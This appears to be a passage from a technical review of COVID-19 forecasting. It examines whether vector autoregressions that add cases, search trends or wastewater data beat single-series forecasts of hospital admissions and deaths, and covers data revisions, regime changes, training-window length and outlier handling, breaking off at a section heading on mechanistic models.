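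### Cases and admissions in Massachusetts and California

Reich and colleagues most directly tested whether adding cases improves a VAR's forecasts of hospital admissions. They forecast daily admissions up to 28 days ahead from three sets of inputs: admissions alone, admissions with cases dated by report, and admissions with cases dated by test. For California, the "test date" was the earliest date recorded for each case, which could be the day symptoms began.

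Their models were small Bayesian VARs. Each used data from up to four recent days, and some also used data from the same days one or two weeks earlier. Combining these lag choices with the options for differencing gave 56 specifications for each set of inputs. The prior pulled all the weights towards zero by an amount estimated from the data. Unlike the Minnesota prior, it treated near and distant lags alike.

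The researchers chose the best specification for each set of inputs using weekly forecasts from the validation period, December 2020 to early June 2021. They then tested these specifications on 51 weekly forecasts from 14 June 2021 to 30 May 2022. Every forecast used all the data since October 2020, so the first test forecast used 257 days of data.

Cases by test date had their highest correlation with admissions three days later in Massachusetts (0.87) and four days later in California (0.81). Cases by report date had their highest correlation with admissions no more than a day apart. Nearly all the correlations stayed above 0.75 when one series was shifted by up to a week in either direction, so they are weak evidence of which series led.

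The order also changed over time. In Massachusetts, admissions rose after cases in spring 2021 but before them in summer 2022. In California, admissions rose before cases in October 2021 but several weeks after them in spring 2022.

The table gives the mean weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, and the share of test outcomes that fell inside the 95% intervals. The report-date cases come from Johns Hopkins University.

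| State and inputs | WIS, validation | WIS, test | Coverage, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, admissions only | 124.8 | 130.0 | 94% |
| California, with report-date cases | 114.1 | 130.2 | 92% |
| California, with test-date cases | 104.8 | 141.3 | 89% |
| Massachusetts, admissions only | 19.6 | 26.4 | 91% |
| Massachusetts, with report-date cases | 18.6 | 24.1 | 94% |
| Massachusetts, with test-date cases | 17.2 | 29.2 | 93% |

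In the validation period, test-date cases lowered the WIS by 16% in California and 12% in Massachusetts. In the test period, they raised it by 9% and 11%. Report-date cases made no difference in California and lowered the test-period WIS by 9% in Massachusetts.

Even that 9% may be mostly luck. Reich and colleagues also tried a second series of report-date cases for California, from the state's health department. Its seven-day averages were nearly identical to those from Johns Hopkins, but its test score was 139.3, or 7% worse. They attribute most of the difference to a single forecast in early January 2022.

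The number of extra coefficients can't explain why adding cases failed to improve the forecasts. In the chosen models, cases added only two to four coefficients to the admissions equation. With 257 days of data, four extra coefficients add less than 2% to the squared error of a one-day forecast. The search for the best specification is also unlikely to be the reason, because every set of inputs had the same 56 candidate specifications. A change in the relationship between cases and admissions fits the results better.

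Forecasts up to two weeks ahead scored similarly with all the inputs. The models with test-date cases scored worse mainly beyond three weeks and near the Omicron peak. In Massachusetts, the test-date model had the most accurate forecasts in 13 of the 15 weeks from November 2021 to February 2022, but its errors in the other two were very large. Reich and colleagues report that their overall results also held for median scores, which two bad weeks would hardly affect, so those weeks may not fully explain the test-date models' worse scores.

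### One success and one failure

Two of the forecasts show how adding cases counted by test date could make forecasts more or less accurate. The table gives the median forecasts of daily admissions four weeks ahead, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Inputs | California, from 12 July to 9 August 2021 | Massachusetts, from 3 to 31 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions only | 458 (174–989) | 441 (258–703) |
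| With report-date cases | 319 (156–633) | 433 (268–691) |
| With test-date cases | 699 (358–1,313) | 1,559 (1,032–2,423) |
| Outcome | 976 | 198 |

In California, the Delta wave was just beginning after six months of decline. Cases by test date showed the rise clearly, and the model used them to forecast 11,343 cases a day for 9 August, not far below the eventual weekly average of 12,840. Using cases by report date, it forecast only 3,602 a day, and its admissions forecast was lower than it would have been without case data.

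In Massachusetts, cases counted by test date had quadrupled in three weeks to about 18,000 a day. The model projected that growth forward to 83,520 a day by the end of January. Cases actually peaked on 8 January at about 23,000 and fell below 5,000 by the end of the month. Linear models tend to overshoot peaks whatever their inputs, but here the cross-lags also carried the overshoot in cases into the admissions forecast.

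Adding test-date cases reduced the forecast error by 241 admissions in California but increased it by 1,118 in Massachusetts, which has less than a fifth of California's population. On a log scale, the increase in Massachusetts was still three times the reduction in California. Reich and colleagues note that hospitals relying on the Massachusetts forecast might have made costly and unnecessary preparations.

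### What data revisions do to a joint forecast

These forecasts all used finalised data, downloaded in July 2022. The models used each Monday's counts on that same Monday, whereas a real forecaster would have had one to three fewer days of data. The latest test-date counts were also incomplete, for about three days in Massachusetts and seven in California. Those gaps are at least as long as the leads of three and four days, so little early warning would have remained.

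The success in California also depended partly on later revisions. The real-time data for July 2021 showed cases rising, but the revised test-date series shows a steeper rise.

Incomplete counts in one series can distort the forecast of another. In the worked example with known weights, log cases grew by 0.20 over the past week, and the model forecast a rise in weekly admissions from 100 to 139 in three weeks. If 15% of the latest week's cases have not yet been reported, the measured growth is only 0.04 and the forecast falls to 108. A model of admissions alone would avoid this problem if the admissions data were complete.

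McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, tested forecasts with both finalised data and the data available in real time. Finalised data made the forecasts look up to 10% better than they were in real time, and changed which indicators ranked best. Two indicators measured the share of doctor's visits for COVID-like symptoms, using insurance claims from different companies. With finalised data, both improved the forecasts by about the same amount. In real time, only the one with smaller revisions gave a clear improvement.

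A forecaster can reduce the problem by dropping the latest few days or by estimating the missing reports first, but dropping days also shortens the lead.

### Small gains in real time

McDonald and colleagues forecast new cases, not admissions, in 306 American hospital regions from June to December 2020. Their model forecasts each horizon directly and has no equation for the indicator, so it is not a VAR. It still allows a clean comparison, because one version uses only case rates from today, one week ago and two weeks ago, and the other adds one indicator at the same three lags. All regions share the same coefficients, so 21 days of data provide 6,426 rows for estimating at most seven of them.

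Four of the five indicators improved forecasts on average, though McDonald and colleagues call the gains modest. Replacing the indicators with random noise gave essentially no improvement, so the indicators contained useful information. But they helped mostly when cases were flat or falling, and two of the indicators based on insurance claims could make forecasts worse when cases were rising.

The exception was Google searches for loss of smell or taste, which improved the average forecast during rises as well. It was also the only indicator the study did not test in real time. Google published the figures at least a week late in 2020, but the forecasts used them with no delay. McDonald and colleagues argue that the delay was avoidable, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have achieved these results.

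The benefit of the indicators was less clear for whole states. McDonald and colleagues suggest that local case counts are noisier and that a second indicator helps average out the noise. An indicator could therefore be useful even if it does not rise or fall before cases do, especially in small regions.

### Admissions in English hospitals

Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, tested whether including cases improves forecasts of admissions to individual hospital trusts. They made forecasts for up to 129 trusts on 30 weekly dates from October 2020 to April 2021. None of their models was a VAR. The single-series benchmark averaged three simple models of past admissions. One alternative was an ARIMA regression that included cases from seven days earlier. The other, a *convolution*, multiplied cases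 by the share who enter hospital and spread the result over the delay to admission.

One week ahead, the convolution's WIS was 6% lower than the benchmark's, and the regression's was 1% lower. Two weeks ahead, the convolution did 9% worse than a forecast of no change. At that horizon it relied heavily on case forecasts, which a separate system published daily. When Meakin and colleagues replaced these with the case counts later observed, the convolution did 33% better than the no-change forecast. The link from cases to admissions was therefore useful, but the case forecasts were often too inaccurate for the model to benefit from it. Some of the worst forecasts were made on 3 and 10 January 2021, just before admissions peaked on 12 January.

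Mellor, Christie and colleagues (2023) used Google searches and NHS 111 contacts instead of cases to forecast hospital admissions during the Omicron waves, in *Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods*. UKHSA used these models operationally in 2022 and 2023. The models are regressions with a lasso penalty, not VARs, and use only indicator values already known on the forecast date. The single-series model extrapolates the current growth rate of admissions. The table gives interval scores for individual trusts.

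| Wave and horizon | Admissions only | Google searches | 111 calls | All indicators in one model | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022, 7 days | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Summer 2022, 14 days | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Summer 2022, 21 days | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Winter 2022/23, 7 days | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Winter 2022/23, 14 days | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
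| Winter 2022/23, 21 days | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

For forecasts 21 days ahead, the model with Google searches scored 10% better than the admissions-only model in summer and 22% better in winter. For forecasts seven days ahead in summer, it scored 6% worse. Putting all the indicators into one model gave worse results in summer than using any single source. Mellor and colleagues suspect that the lasso did not select well among so many similar series. This problem could also affect a VAR with many indicators.

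The indicators may account for only part of the improvement in the forecasts. The admissions-only model overshot the peak because it extrapolated growth, while the indicator models' forecasts rose too slowly during growth and mostly avoided the overshoot. Any model that forecasts less growth will do better at a peak, whatever its inputs. Running the indicator models without the indicators would have shown how much of the improvement came from the indicators themselves. The average of the four models did well partly because it combined forecasts that were too high with others that were too low.

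### Wastewater

Infected people shed the virus into sewage whether or not they take a test, so wastewater data avoid some of the problems with case counts. In *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025) used national data from June 2022 to the end of 2023. The virus level in wastewater correlated most strongly with hospital admissions eight days later, at 0.86, compared with 0.81 for same-day admissions. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact lead is doubtful.

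In 68 separate seven-day tests on retrospective data, an ARIMA model of admissions had a mean absolute percentage error of 4.8% without wastewater data and 5.4% with it. Adding wastewater data lowered the average error of two machine-learning methods, from 8.5% to 6.6% and from 8.7% to 7.3%, but both remained less accurate than ARIMA alone.

The target was a seven-day average of admissions, which made the task easy for a single-series model because about 43% of the daily values in the averages were already known when the forecast began. Many of the daily values were also already known in the Gulf study by Rajab and colleagues. Wastewater data might improve forecasts more for daily admissions or at longer horizons.

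Results from the United States are more favourable. According to *EpiFlow*, Zhao and colleagues had earlier found, using about a year of data from Detroit, that a VAR with wastewater data forecast cases better than an ARIMA model. *EpiFlow* uses a two-series VAR of weekly wastewater levels and hospital admissions in Virginia, from October 2021 to December 2023. It refits the model every week to a recent window, usually of 10 to 16 weeks. With two lags, a 12-week window leaves only ten observations to estimate the five coefficients in each equation.

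The VAR with smoothed wastewater data had the best WIS overall. The table shows how often the 95% intervals for forecasts four weeks ahead contained the outcome.

| Phase of the epidemic | ARIMA | ARIMA with wastewater | VAR with wastewater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 43% | 44% | 66% |
| Plateau | 64% | 32% | 82% |
| Decline | 56% | 43% | 73% |

The VAR's coverage was much better than ARIMA's, though still far below 95%. But adding wastewater to the ARIMA model hardly changed its coverage in surges and worsened it in the other phases, so the VAR's advantage may come partly from its form or from the width of its intervals. Comparing the VAR with an autoregression of admissions that has the same two lags and window would show how much the wastewater contributed.

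There is some evidence that the wastewater data contributed. Wastewater often Granger-caused admissions during surges, with a lead of one or two weeks, although at other times the relationship weakened or reversed. When the researchers simulated reporting delays of one and two weeks, the VAR became less accurate but still scored better than ARIMA.

The benefit can also vary between sites. The review *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* describes a system that forecast cases from wastewater and environmental data. The system beat a naive forecast by 21% at one site and by a negligible amount at another.

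### Deaths

Earlier indicators should help more with deaths, because deaths lag further behind them. In Ottawa and Hamilton, wastewater led deaths by 19 to 20 days before mass vaccination and by 9 to 18 days afterwards, according to *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*. Even the shorter lead leaves more than a week for reporting and planning.

*On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts* (Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher, 2022) provides indirect evidence. It compares an extrapolation of the recent trend in weekly US COVID-19 deaths with the Forecast Hub's combined forecast, which draws on dozens of models and many kinds of data. From June 2020 to June 2021, the extrapolation's total error was 6% lower than the Hub's for forecasts one week ahead, but the Hub's was about 35% lower at four weeks.

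One would expect this pattern if cases and other early indicators help. Most people who will die in the next week fell ill some time ago, so the trend in deaths already largely reflects their wave of infections. A forecast three or four weeks ahead may depend on a turn in cases that has not yet reached the death count. But the Hub's models differ from a trend line in many other ways, so we cannot tell from the study how much the case data contributed. The simple method also appears to have used revised death counts, which the Hub's teams did not have.

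Rajab and colleagues came closest to a direct test. In the United Arab Emirates, they found that a VAR of cases and deaths forecast better than a single-series model, but they compared the two over only one ten-day period. A test over many dates would need to compare forecasts of deaths with and without cases, especially two or three weeks ahead, where case data are most likely to help because deaths lag behind cases.

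### What a fair comparison needs

The studies differ in ways that affect how much their results say about VARs.

| Study | VAR? | Single-series comparison | Forecast dates | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reich and colleagues | Yes | Same type of model, without cases | 51 weekly | Finalised |
| McDonald and colleagues | No | Same model, without the indicator | 206 daily | Real-time, except Google searches |
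| Meakin and colleagues | No | Average of three simple models | 30 weekly | Case forecasts published daily |
| Mellor and colleagues (forecasts) | No | Extrapolated growth rate | Weekly, two waves | Models in operational use |
| Radermacher and colleagues | No | Same ARIMA, without wastewater | 68 weekly | Retrospective |
| *EpiFlow* | Yes | ARIMA | About 70 weekly | Past data with simulated delays |

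None of these studies used archived real-time data to compare a VAR with its own single-series version. In such a comparison, both models should have the same transformation, training window and method for setting intervals, and their lags should be chosen with an equally thorough search. Otherwise, improvement from the added indicator can't be separated from improvement due to a better model. A no-change forecast is a useful second benchmark, because a joint model can beat a poor single-series model and still do no better than assuming the latest value will persist.

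Both the forecasts and the choice of lags, smoothing and indicators should use only the counts published by each forecast date. If a series is published three days late, the model must not use that series' counts for the last three days before the forecast.

Small gains take many forecasts to detect. Suppose a joint model lowers the score by 5% on average, but the difference varies between forecasts with a standard deviation of 30%. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after 144 independent forecasts. The 51 test dates used by Reich and colleagues cover only about 13 separate four-week periods, and adding regions that share the same waves helps only partly.

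A comparison of two models should use the difference between their scores on each date. Radermacher and colleagues instead checked whether the confidence intervals of the average errors overlapped. Both models forecast the same easy and hard weeks, so these intervals can overlap widely even when one model is consistently better.

Studies should report separate scores for periods of growth, peaks and decline alongside the average, because hospitals most need a warning when the trend is about to change. But scoring only the weeks when numbers rose, as in the mpox study, favors a model that always forecasts a rise. One remedy is to group forecasts by what was known on the forecast date, such as whether admissions had risen over the previous two weeks. The group with rising admissions then includes both waves that kept growing and waves that were about to peak, so the score reflects false warnings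 as well as correct ones.

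## Does a longer history help when the epidemic keeps changing?

A longer record gives more precise estimates only if the relations between the indicators stay the same, and in an epidemic they often change. CDC compared the peaks of American COVID-19 waves and found 68 hospital admissions per 1,000 cases in the winter of 2020–21, but only 27 per 1,000 in the Omicron wave a year later. The variant, the level of immunity and the use of tests had all changed. A modeller in early 2022 could keep the older data and estimate a relation that no longer held, or drop them and be left with a few weeks of data.

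### When older days do more harm than good

Suppose a modeller estimates the logarithm of admissions per case by averaging it over past days. Each day's value has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $n$ days from the current regime and $m$ from an earlier one, in which the log ratio differed by $\delta$. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{recent days only: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{all days: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}+\Big(\frac{m}{n+m}\Big)^2\delta^2$$

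The older days reduce the error only if

$$|\delta|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}$$

With 30 recent days, 270 older ones and a $\sigma$ of 0.2, the older data improve the estimate only if the log ratio of admissions to cases has changed by less than 0.038, or about 4% in the ratio. The fall from 68 to 27 admissions per 1,000 cases is a change of 0.92 in logs. Using all 300 days would reduce the random error from 0.037 to 0.012, but the estimate would be about 62 admissions per 1,000 cases when the true figure was 27. At 10,000 cases a day, the model would predict 620 admissions instead of 270. If the noise persisted from day to day, so that the 300 days had only a tenth of the information, the 4% limit would rise to about 13%, still far below the actual change.

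A VAR in growth rates mostly avoids this error, because differencing removes a constant ratio, but its weights can still change. Suppose the delay to admission shortens, and the weight on case growth at some lag falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Fitting the model to 240 days from before the change and 60 days from after it gives an average estimate of 0.44. If the innovations are as variable as case growth, the mean squared error of that estimate is 3.7 times that of an estimate from the 60 new days alone.

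That calculation has one weight, whereas a model with three series and 14 lags has 43 coefficients per equation, far too many to estimate from 60 days of data. Shortening a VAR's window usually requires using fewer lags or shrinking the coefficients more strongly.

### How often the relation changed

Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund (2021), in *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data*, looked for dates when the relation between US COVID-19 cases and deaths changed. They regressed weekly deaths on the previous week's cases, using 82 weeks of data from January 2020 to August 2021. They found two breaks in the national data. Each additional 1,000 cases was associated with 59 deaths the following week until May 2020, 14 from then until March 2021, and 6 afterwards. Data for 60 states and territories showed another break in December 2020, and the estimates for the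 four periods were 75, 12, 16 and 8 deaths per 1,000 cases.

Some of this may come from the regression's one-week lag, which is shorter than the usual delay from a positive test to death. Deaths therefore look low relative to recent cases while a wave grows, and high while it recedes. The rise from 12 to 16 began just before the winter peak, as would happen if the lag were too short. The number of breaks in the state data also depended on the settings, and under one setting the step-by-step test found none at the 1% level. But a short lag can't plausibly explain the fall from 59 to 6, which Ditzen and colleagues attribute to scarce testing early on and vaccination later.

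Such tests are of limited use to a forecaster because they need data from after the break. By default, the software requires each regime to cover at least 15% of the record, so here it cannot place a break in roughly the last 12 weeks.

Bai, Safikhani and Michailidis (2021), in *Hybrid Modeling of Regional COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in the U.S*, combined break detection with a VAR. They started with the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and let its transmission and recovery rates jump at dates chosen by an algorithm. They then added the influence of neighbouring regions and a VAR for the remaining errors. In data from March 2020 to March 2021, some breaks fell close to stay-at-home orders and early reopenings. Adding the regional influence and the VAR sometimes reduced the prediction error by around 80% compared with the SIR model with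 breaks alone. That model is easy to beat because it has no error term to correct for its latest forecast misses, and the comparison doesn't show whether the hybrid beats an ordinary VAR.

### Why forecasts carry growth through a peak

At 5% growth a day, 100 daily admissions become 392 after 28 days. A stationary VAR in growth rates predicts a slowdown, but its weights fix how quickly growth slows. If each day's growth is 0.95 times the previous day's, admissions still double in four weeks.

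In the SIR model, growth slows because infections use up susceptible people. The number of infected people grows each day by the fraction

$$\beta S-\gamma$$

where $S$ is the susceptible share of the population, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\gamma$ is the recovery rate. Take a new virus with $\beta=0.15$ and $\gamma=0.10$, when everyone is susceptible. Infections grow by 5% a day and stop growing once a third of the population has caught the virus. Now take a more transmissible variant with $\beta=0.30$, when half the population is already immune. Infections again grow by 5% a day, but they stop growing after only another sixth of the population has been infected.

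A VAR given the same recent growth in both epidemics makes the same forecast for both. Its equations don't include $S$ or account for people who stay at home when they hear that hospitals are full. A longer history adds more peaks, but the fixed weights are then a compromise between fitting growth, peak and decline. Several lags might capture a gradual slowdown before a peak, if reporting noise doesn't hide it. In the Massachusetts forecast of January 2022, the model extended case growth too far.

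*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) examined combinations of forecasts from the American Forecast Hub, some of which gave more weight to teams with good scores over the previous 12 weeks. The teams with the best records seemed able to capture changes in trend for deaths, but they were often just extrapolating for cases. This is probably partly because cases are an early indicator of deaths, and there is no equally good early indicator of cases.

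### Bending the forecast near a peak

Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, propose a correction called *epimodulation*, which can be applied to the output of any forecasting model. It multiplies the forecast for $h$ days ahead by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde y_{t+h}=\hat y_{t+h}\,\exp\Big(-\theta\sum_{i=1}^{h}\hat y_{t+i}\Big)$$

The sum is the number of admissions forecast up to that day, a stand-in for the number of people no longer susceptible. To estimate $\theta$, the only new parameter, the forecaster repeats the forecasts for past dates and picks the value that gives the smallest squared error. The table shows the effect on admissions that start at 100 a day and grow by 5% a day, with $\theta = 0.0002$.

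| Days ahead | Original forecast | Factor | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 141 | 0.84 | 119 |
| 14 | 198 | 0.66 | 131 |
| 18 | 241 | 0.55 | 133 |
| 21 | 279 | 0.47 | 132 |
| 28 | 392 | 0.29 | 115 |

The corrected forecast peaks on day 18. But the sum restarts from zero on every forecast date, so it doesn't include the people the epidemic has already infected. The two SIR epidemics above would still get the same forecast if $\theta$ were the same. This fits Gibson and colleagues' description of the method as a constrained bias correction for models that tend to overshoot peaks. Their published formula for fitting $\theta$ uses each day's forecast where the main formula uses the running total, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

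They tested it on three single-series methods. The COVID-19 forecasts, made weekly from October 2020 to September 2023, covered daily admissions in 50 states and three territories. The influenza forecasts covered weekly admissions from January 2022 to May 2023. The table gives the reduction in mean absolute error. The largest waves are Omicron in January and February 2022 and the 2022/23 influenza season.

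| Disease and method | Overall | Largest wave | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| COVID-19, Holt–Winters | 12.5% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| COVID-19, spline | 8.2% | 19.8% | −2.0% | 11.3% |
| Influenza, ARIMA | 17.6% | 23.9% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Influenza, Holt–Winters | 17.7% | 24.4% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Influenza, spline | 23.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% | 26.5% |

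Holt–Winters is a form of exponential smoothing, and a spline is a flexible curve fitted through the data. The correction also improved the Forecast Hub's combined COVID-19 forecast by 5.2% overall, and by 10.0% around the peaks. The gains around peaks somewhat overstate the method's value, because it can only lower a forecast and nobody knows until later which weeks came just before a peak. The overall gains don't have this problem, and they are large for a method with one parameter. The spline's one-week COVID-19 forecasts got slightly worse, although Gibson and colleagues write that the correction did not reduce accuracy at any horizon.

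Gibson and colleagues did not try the correction on a VAR. They deliberately chose methods without extra indicators, because the relation between those indicators and the epidemic can change during an outbreak. The correction would be easy to apply to a VAR's admissions forecast. The Massachusetts failure seems to suggest correcting the case forecasts too, before they enter the admissions equation, but whether to do so is less clear. Either way, the method needs data from an earlier wave. In their simulated epidemic, $\theta$ stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so the correction offers little help with the first peak of a new disease.

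### Ways of discounting old data

An *expanding window* uses every day up to the forecast date, and a *rolling window* uses only a fixed number of the most recent days. *Down-weighting* keeps the older days but gives them less weight. A model with *time-varying coefficients* lets its coefficients drift, usually as a random walk.

If day $t$ has weight $w_t$ in the estimation, the effective number of observations is

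$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_t w_t\big)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

Suppose a coefficient drifts in daily steps with standard deviation $\tau$, and one day's data give an estimate of it with error $\sigma$. The best estimate then uses about $2\sigma/\tau$ effective days of data, provided the record is at least a few times longer than that. The table assumes 300 usable days and a regime change 30 days ago.

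| Method | Effective days | Weight on data from before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 300 | 90% |
| Rolling window, 90 days | 90 | 67% |
| Weight halves every 60 days | 163 | 70% |
| Weight halves every 30 days | 86 | 50% |
| Drifting coefficient, $\tau=0.03\sigma$ | 67 | 41% |

Halving each observation's weight every 30 days leaves about the same effective sample size as a 90-day window but gives less weight to data from the old regime, so gradual down-weighting looks like the better choice here. A rolling window, however, eventually drops a reporting fault completely. With 43 coefficients per equation, either method leaves about two effective days of data per coefficient.

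Medeiros and colleagues combined two of these methods. Within their 28-day window, they repeated the last four observations, the latest one four times and earlier ones less often. This leaves about 20 effective days by the formula above. The software also counts the repeated rows as extra data, so ordinary standard errors come out too small. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) used harmonic weights, which favour recent weeks, to forecast weekly deaths in London's first wave.

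Time-varying coefficients can describe changes that fixed ones miss. *Time-Varying Poisson Autoregression* (2022) fitted a single-series model to Italian COVID-19 cases, and one of its coefficients moved between about −0.2 and 0.8. It was lowest at the end of the first wave, in late June 2020, and highest near the start of each wave. The model fitted the data better than a fixed-coefficient version, but the comparison was in-sample, which favours more flexible models. Forecasting also requires future values of the coefficient. If the coefficient is modelled as a random walk, its forecast is its latest value, so a forecast of cases made early in a wave would carry the high value forward.

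Rolling estimates can also make the evidence look more extensive than it is. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) used 400-day windows, moved forward one day at a time. Each window had only 223 forecast dates for training after allowing for 14 days of history, a 14-day horizon and a test period. Neighbouring windows shared 399 of their 400 days, so a result that appears in hundreds of windows may be based on very few separate episodes.

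### Extreme observations

Economists faced a related problem in 2020, when a few months of pandemic data threatened to distort models built on decades of ordinary ones. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, used monthly American data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. They kept the coefficients fixed and multiplied the innovations by a scale $s_t$:

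$$y_t=\nu+A_1y_{t-1}+\dots+A_py_{t-p}+s_te_t$$

The scale $s_t$ is 1 before March 2020, and its estimated values for March, April and May are about 17, 70 and 20. Estimation weights each month by $1/s_t^2$, so April 2020 counts about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month.

When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months as ordinary data, the impulse responses became explosive. Dropping the months gave nearly the same responses as rescaling them, so they consider dropping them acceptable for estimating coefficients. They do not consider it acceptable for forecasting, because it assumes that future innovations will be as small as those before the pandemic, which makes the forecast intervals too narrow. They made this argument in August 2020, before there were outcomes to test it on. In the abstract of that version, they wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates" uncertainty, but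 they changed this to "may" underestimate it in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022).

Kim (2025), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with outlier-robust VAR*, used later data to test a VAR that keeps the extreme months but limits the influence on the coefficients of any residual beyond a threshold. Kim compared its forecasts with those of an ordinary VAR for five variables at four horizons, using 40 monthly forecast dates from March 2020 to June 2023. The root mean squared errors of the two models were within 4% of each other in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The robust model's error was lower in the other three, by 25% for employment growth four months ahead.

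Lenza and Primiceri's down-weighting of extreme months only partly carries over to epidemic counts. It applies best to reporting faults with known dates, such as a backlog of cases published in one day. Even then, their single scale for all series would be wrong, because a backlog of cases does not make the admissions data less reliable. Down-weighting is harder to justify for waves, which the model has to forecast. The three extreme months were a tiny part of a 378-month record, while a 300-day epidemic record may contain only two or three waves. If a new variant has changed the coefficients, the unusual recent days are also the most relevant ones, and down-weighting them would keep the estimates close to a relation that no longer holds.

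The warning about uncertainty still applies in full. Suppose the innovations have a standard deviation of 0.05 on 270 quiet days and 0.20 on 30 days of a volatile wave. If the modeller drops the wave from the data, a one-day-ahead 95% interval will contain only about 38% of outcomes in the next wave of the same kind. Keeping the wave raises this to 56%, which is still poor because the model averages the variance of the two phases, whereas the intervals need to widen when a wave begins.

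### How much training length mattered in practice

Many COVID-19 forecasters chose very short windows. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics, Nowcasting and Forecasting of COVID-19 in the United States* (2020) used nine days of county data to forecast infections and deaths over the next seven, because nine days gave the smallest prediction error. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* used 21 days for Germany after comparing several lengths, and McDonald and colleagues also used 21. These models could use such short windows because they pooled data from many regions. Least squares could not estimate a VAR with 14 daily lags for a single region from 21 days of data.

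Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models*, tested how training length affected forecasts of daily cases and deaths in California, New York, Texas, Minnesota and Hawaii. They compared three training periods: all data since the state's first case or death, the latest 200 days, and the 124 or 145 days since vaccination began in mid-December 2020. They used a seasonal ARIMA, a compartmental model similar to SIR and a neural network, but no VAR. The table gives the average reduction in mean absolute error from improving one choice at a time. For training length, the starting point was 200 days.

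| Forecast | Choice of model | Training length | Tuning of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 7 days | 29% | 22% | 20% |
| Cases, 28 days | 28% | 16% | 13% |
| Deaths, 7 days | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Deaths, 28 days | 21% | 13% | 12% |

Training length mattered more than tuning and less than the choice of model, but these averages don't show whether longer or shorter records were better. They also overstate what a forecaster could gain, because Zhao and colleagues measured the improvement on the same final 7 or 28 days they used to identify the best length. The baseline was the compartmental model, so the effect on an autoregression could differ.

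A long record doesn't guarantee a good VAR. Hellstern and Shojaie's models for New York City did no better than a forecast of no change, despite more than four years of daily data. To avoid relying on a single training window length, a forecaster can follow *Comparing training window selection methods for prediction in non‐stationary time series*, which treats each window as a separate candidate model and either selects one or combines several. With a VAR, the forecaster could average forecasts from windows of 90, 180 and 300 days, using fewer lags in the shortest.

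## How do other kinds of model cope with short histories?

A VAR's weights come mainly from the series it is fitted to, even when a prior restrains them. Other models add information from elsewhere, such as the biology of infection, unrelated time series, other diseases or simulated outbreaks. This information helps only if the new epidemic resembles its source.

### One hidden epidemic behind all the indicators

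Cases, admissions and deaths all result from the same infections, which nobody counts directly. A *state-space model* has one set of equations for a hidden quantity, here the daily number of new infections $I_t$, and another for how each indicator depends on it. Expected admissions, for example, are

$$\mathrm{E}[h_t]=r_h\sum_{d\ge 0} f_h(d)\,I_{t-d}$$

Here $r_h$ is the share of infected people who enter hospital, and $f_h(d)$ is the share of those admissions that happen $d$ days after infection. Cases and deaths have equations of the same form. The model is *mechanistic* if the infections follow a description of how the disease spreads, such as the SIR model.

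This structure needs far fewer parameters than a VAR. If a mean and a spread describe each delay, each of the three indicators needs three parameters, or nine in total. A simple SIR model adds a transmission rate, a recovery rate and a starting number of infections, which makes 12. A VAR of the same series with 14 daily lags has 129. A longer delay changes the value of one parameter in the mechanistic model but adds none. Modellers can also take the delays from patient records before the epidemic series are long enough to estimate them.

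However, twelve parameters are too few for a real epidemic. The SIR model produces a single wave if the transmission rate is constant, so modellers let the rate change. Using a new rate every week adds about 42 parameters over 300 days, although a prior usually keeps neighbouring weeks similar. The forecast then depends on the transmission rate in the coming weeks, which nobody has observed. If the rate can vary freely, modellers also can't determine the true number of infections from the counts alone, because doubling $I_t$ and halving every share gives the same expected counts. They need other evidence, such as antibody surveys.

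Peng, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes*, apply the idea to wastewater and hospital admissions in Ottawa. They point out that the same virus level in wastewater can go with very different numbers of admissions, depending on the variant. Their model therefore gives each variant its own rate of virus shedding and its own risk of admission, and treats the two series as independent once the infections are known. A VAR with fixed weights would have to average over the variants.

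The study estimates past infections and risks but does not test forecasts. It models each wave of infections with one or more bell curves, each with a height, a date and a width. Before a wave has peaked, many bell curves fit the data about equally well, so this version would forecast the next few weeks poorly.

### A VAR against mechanistic models

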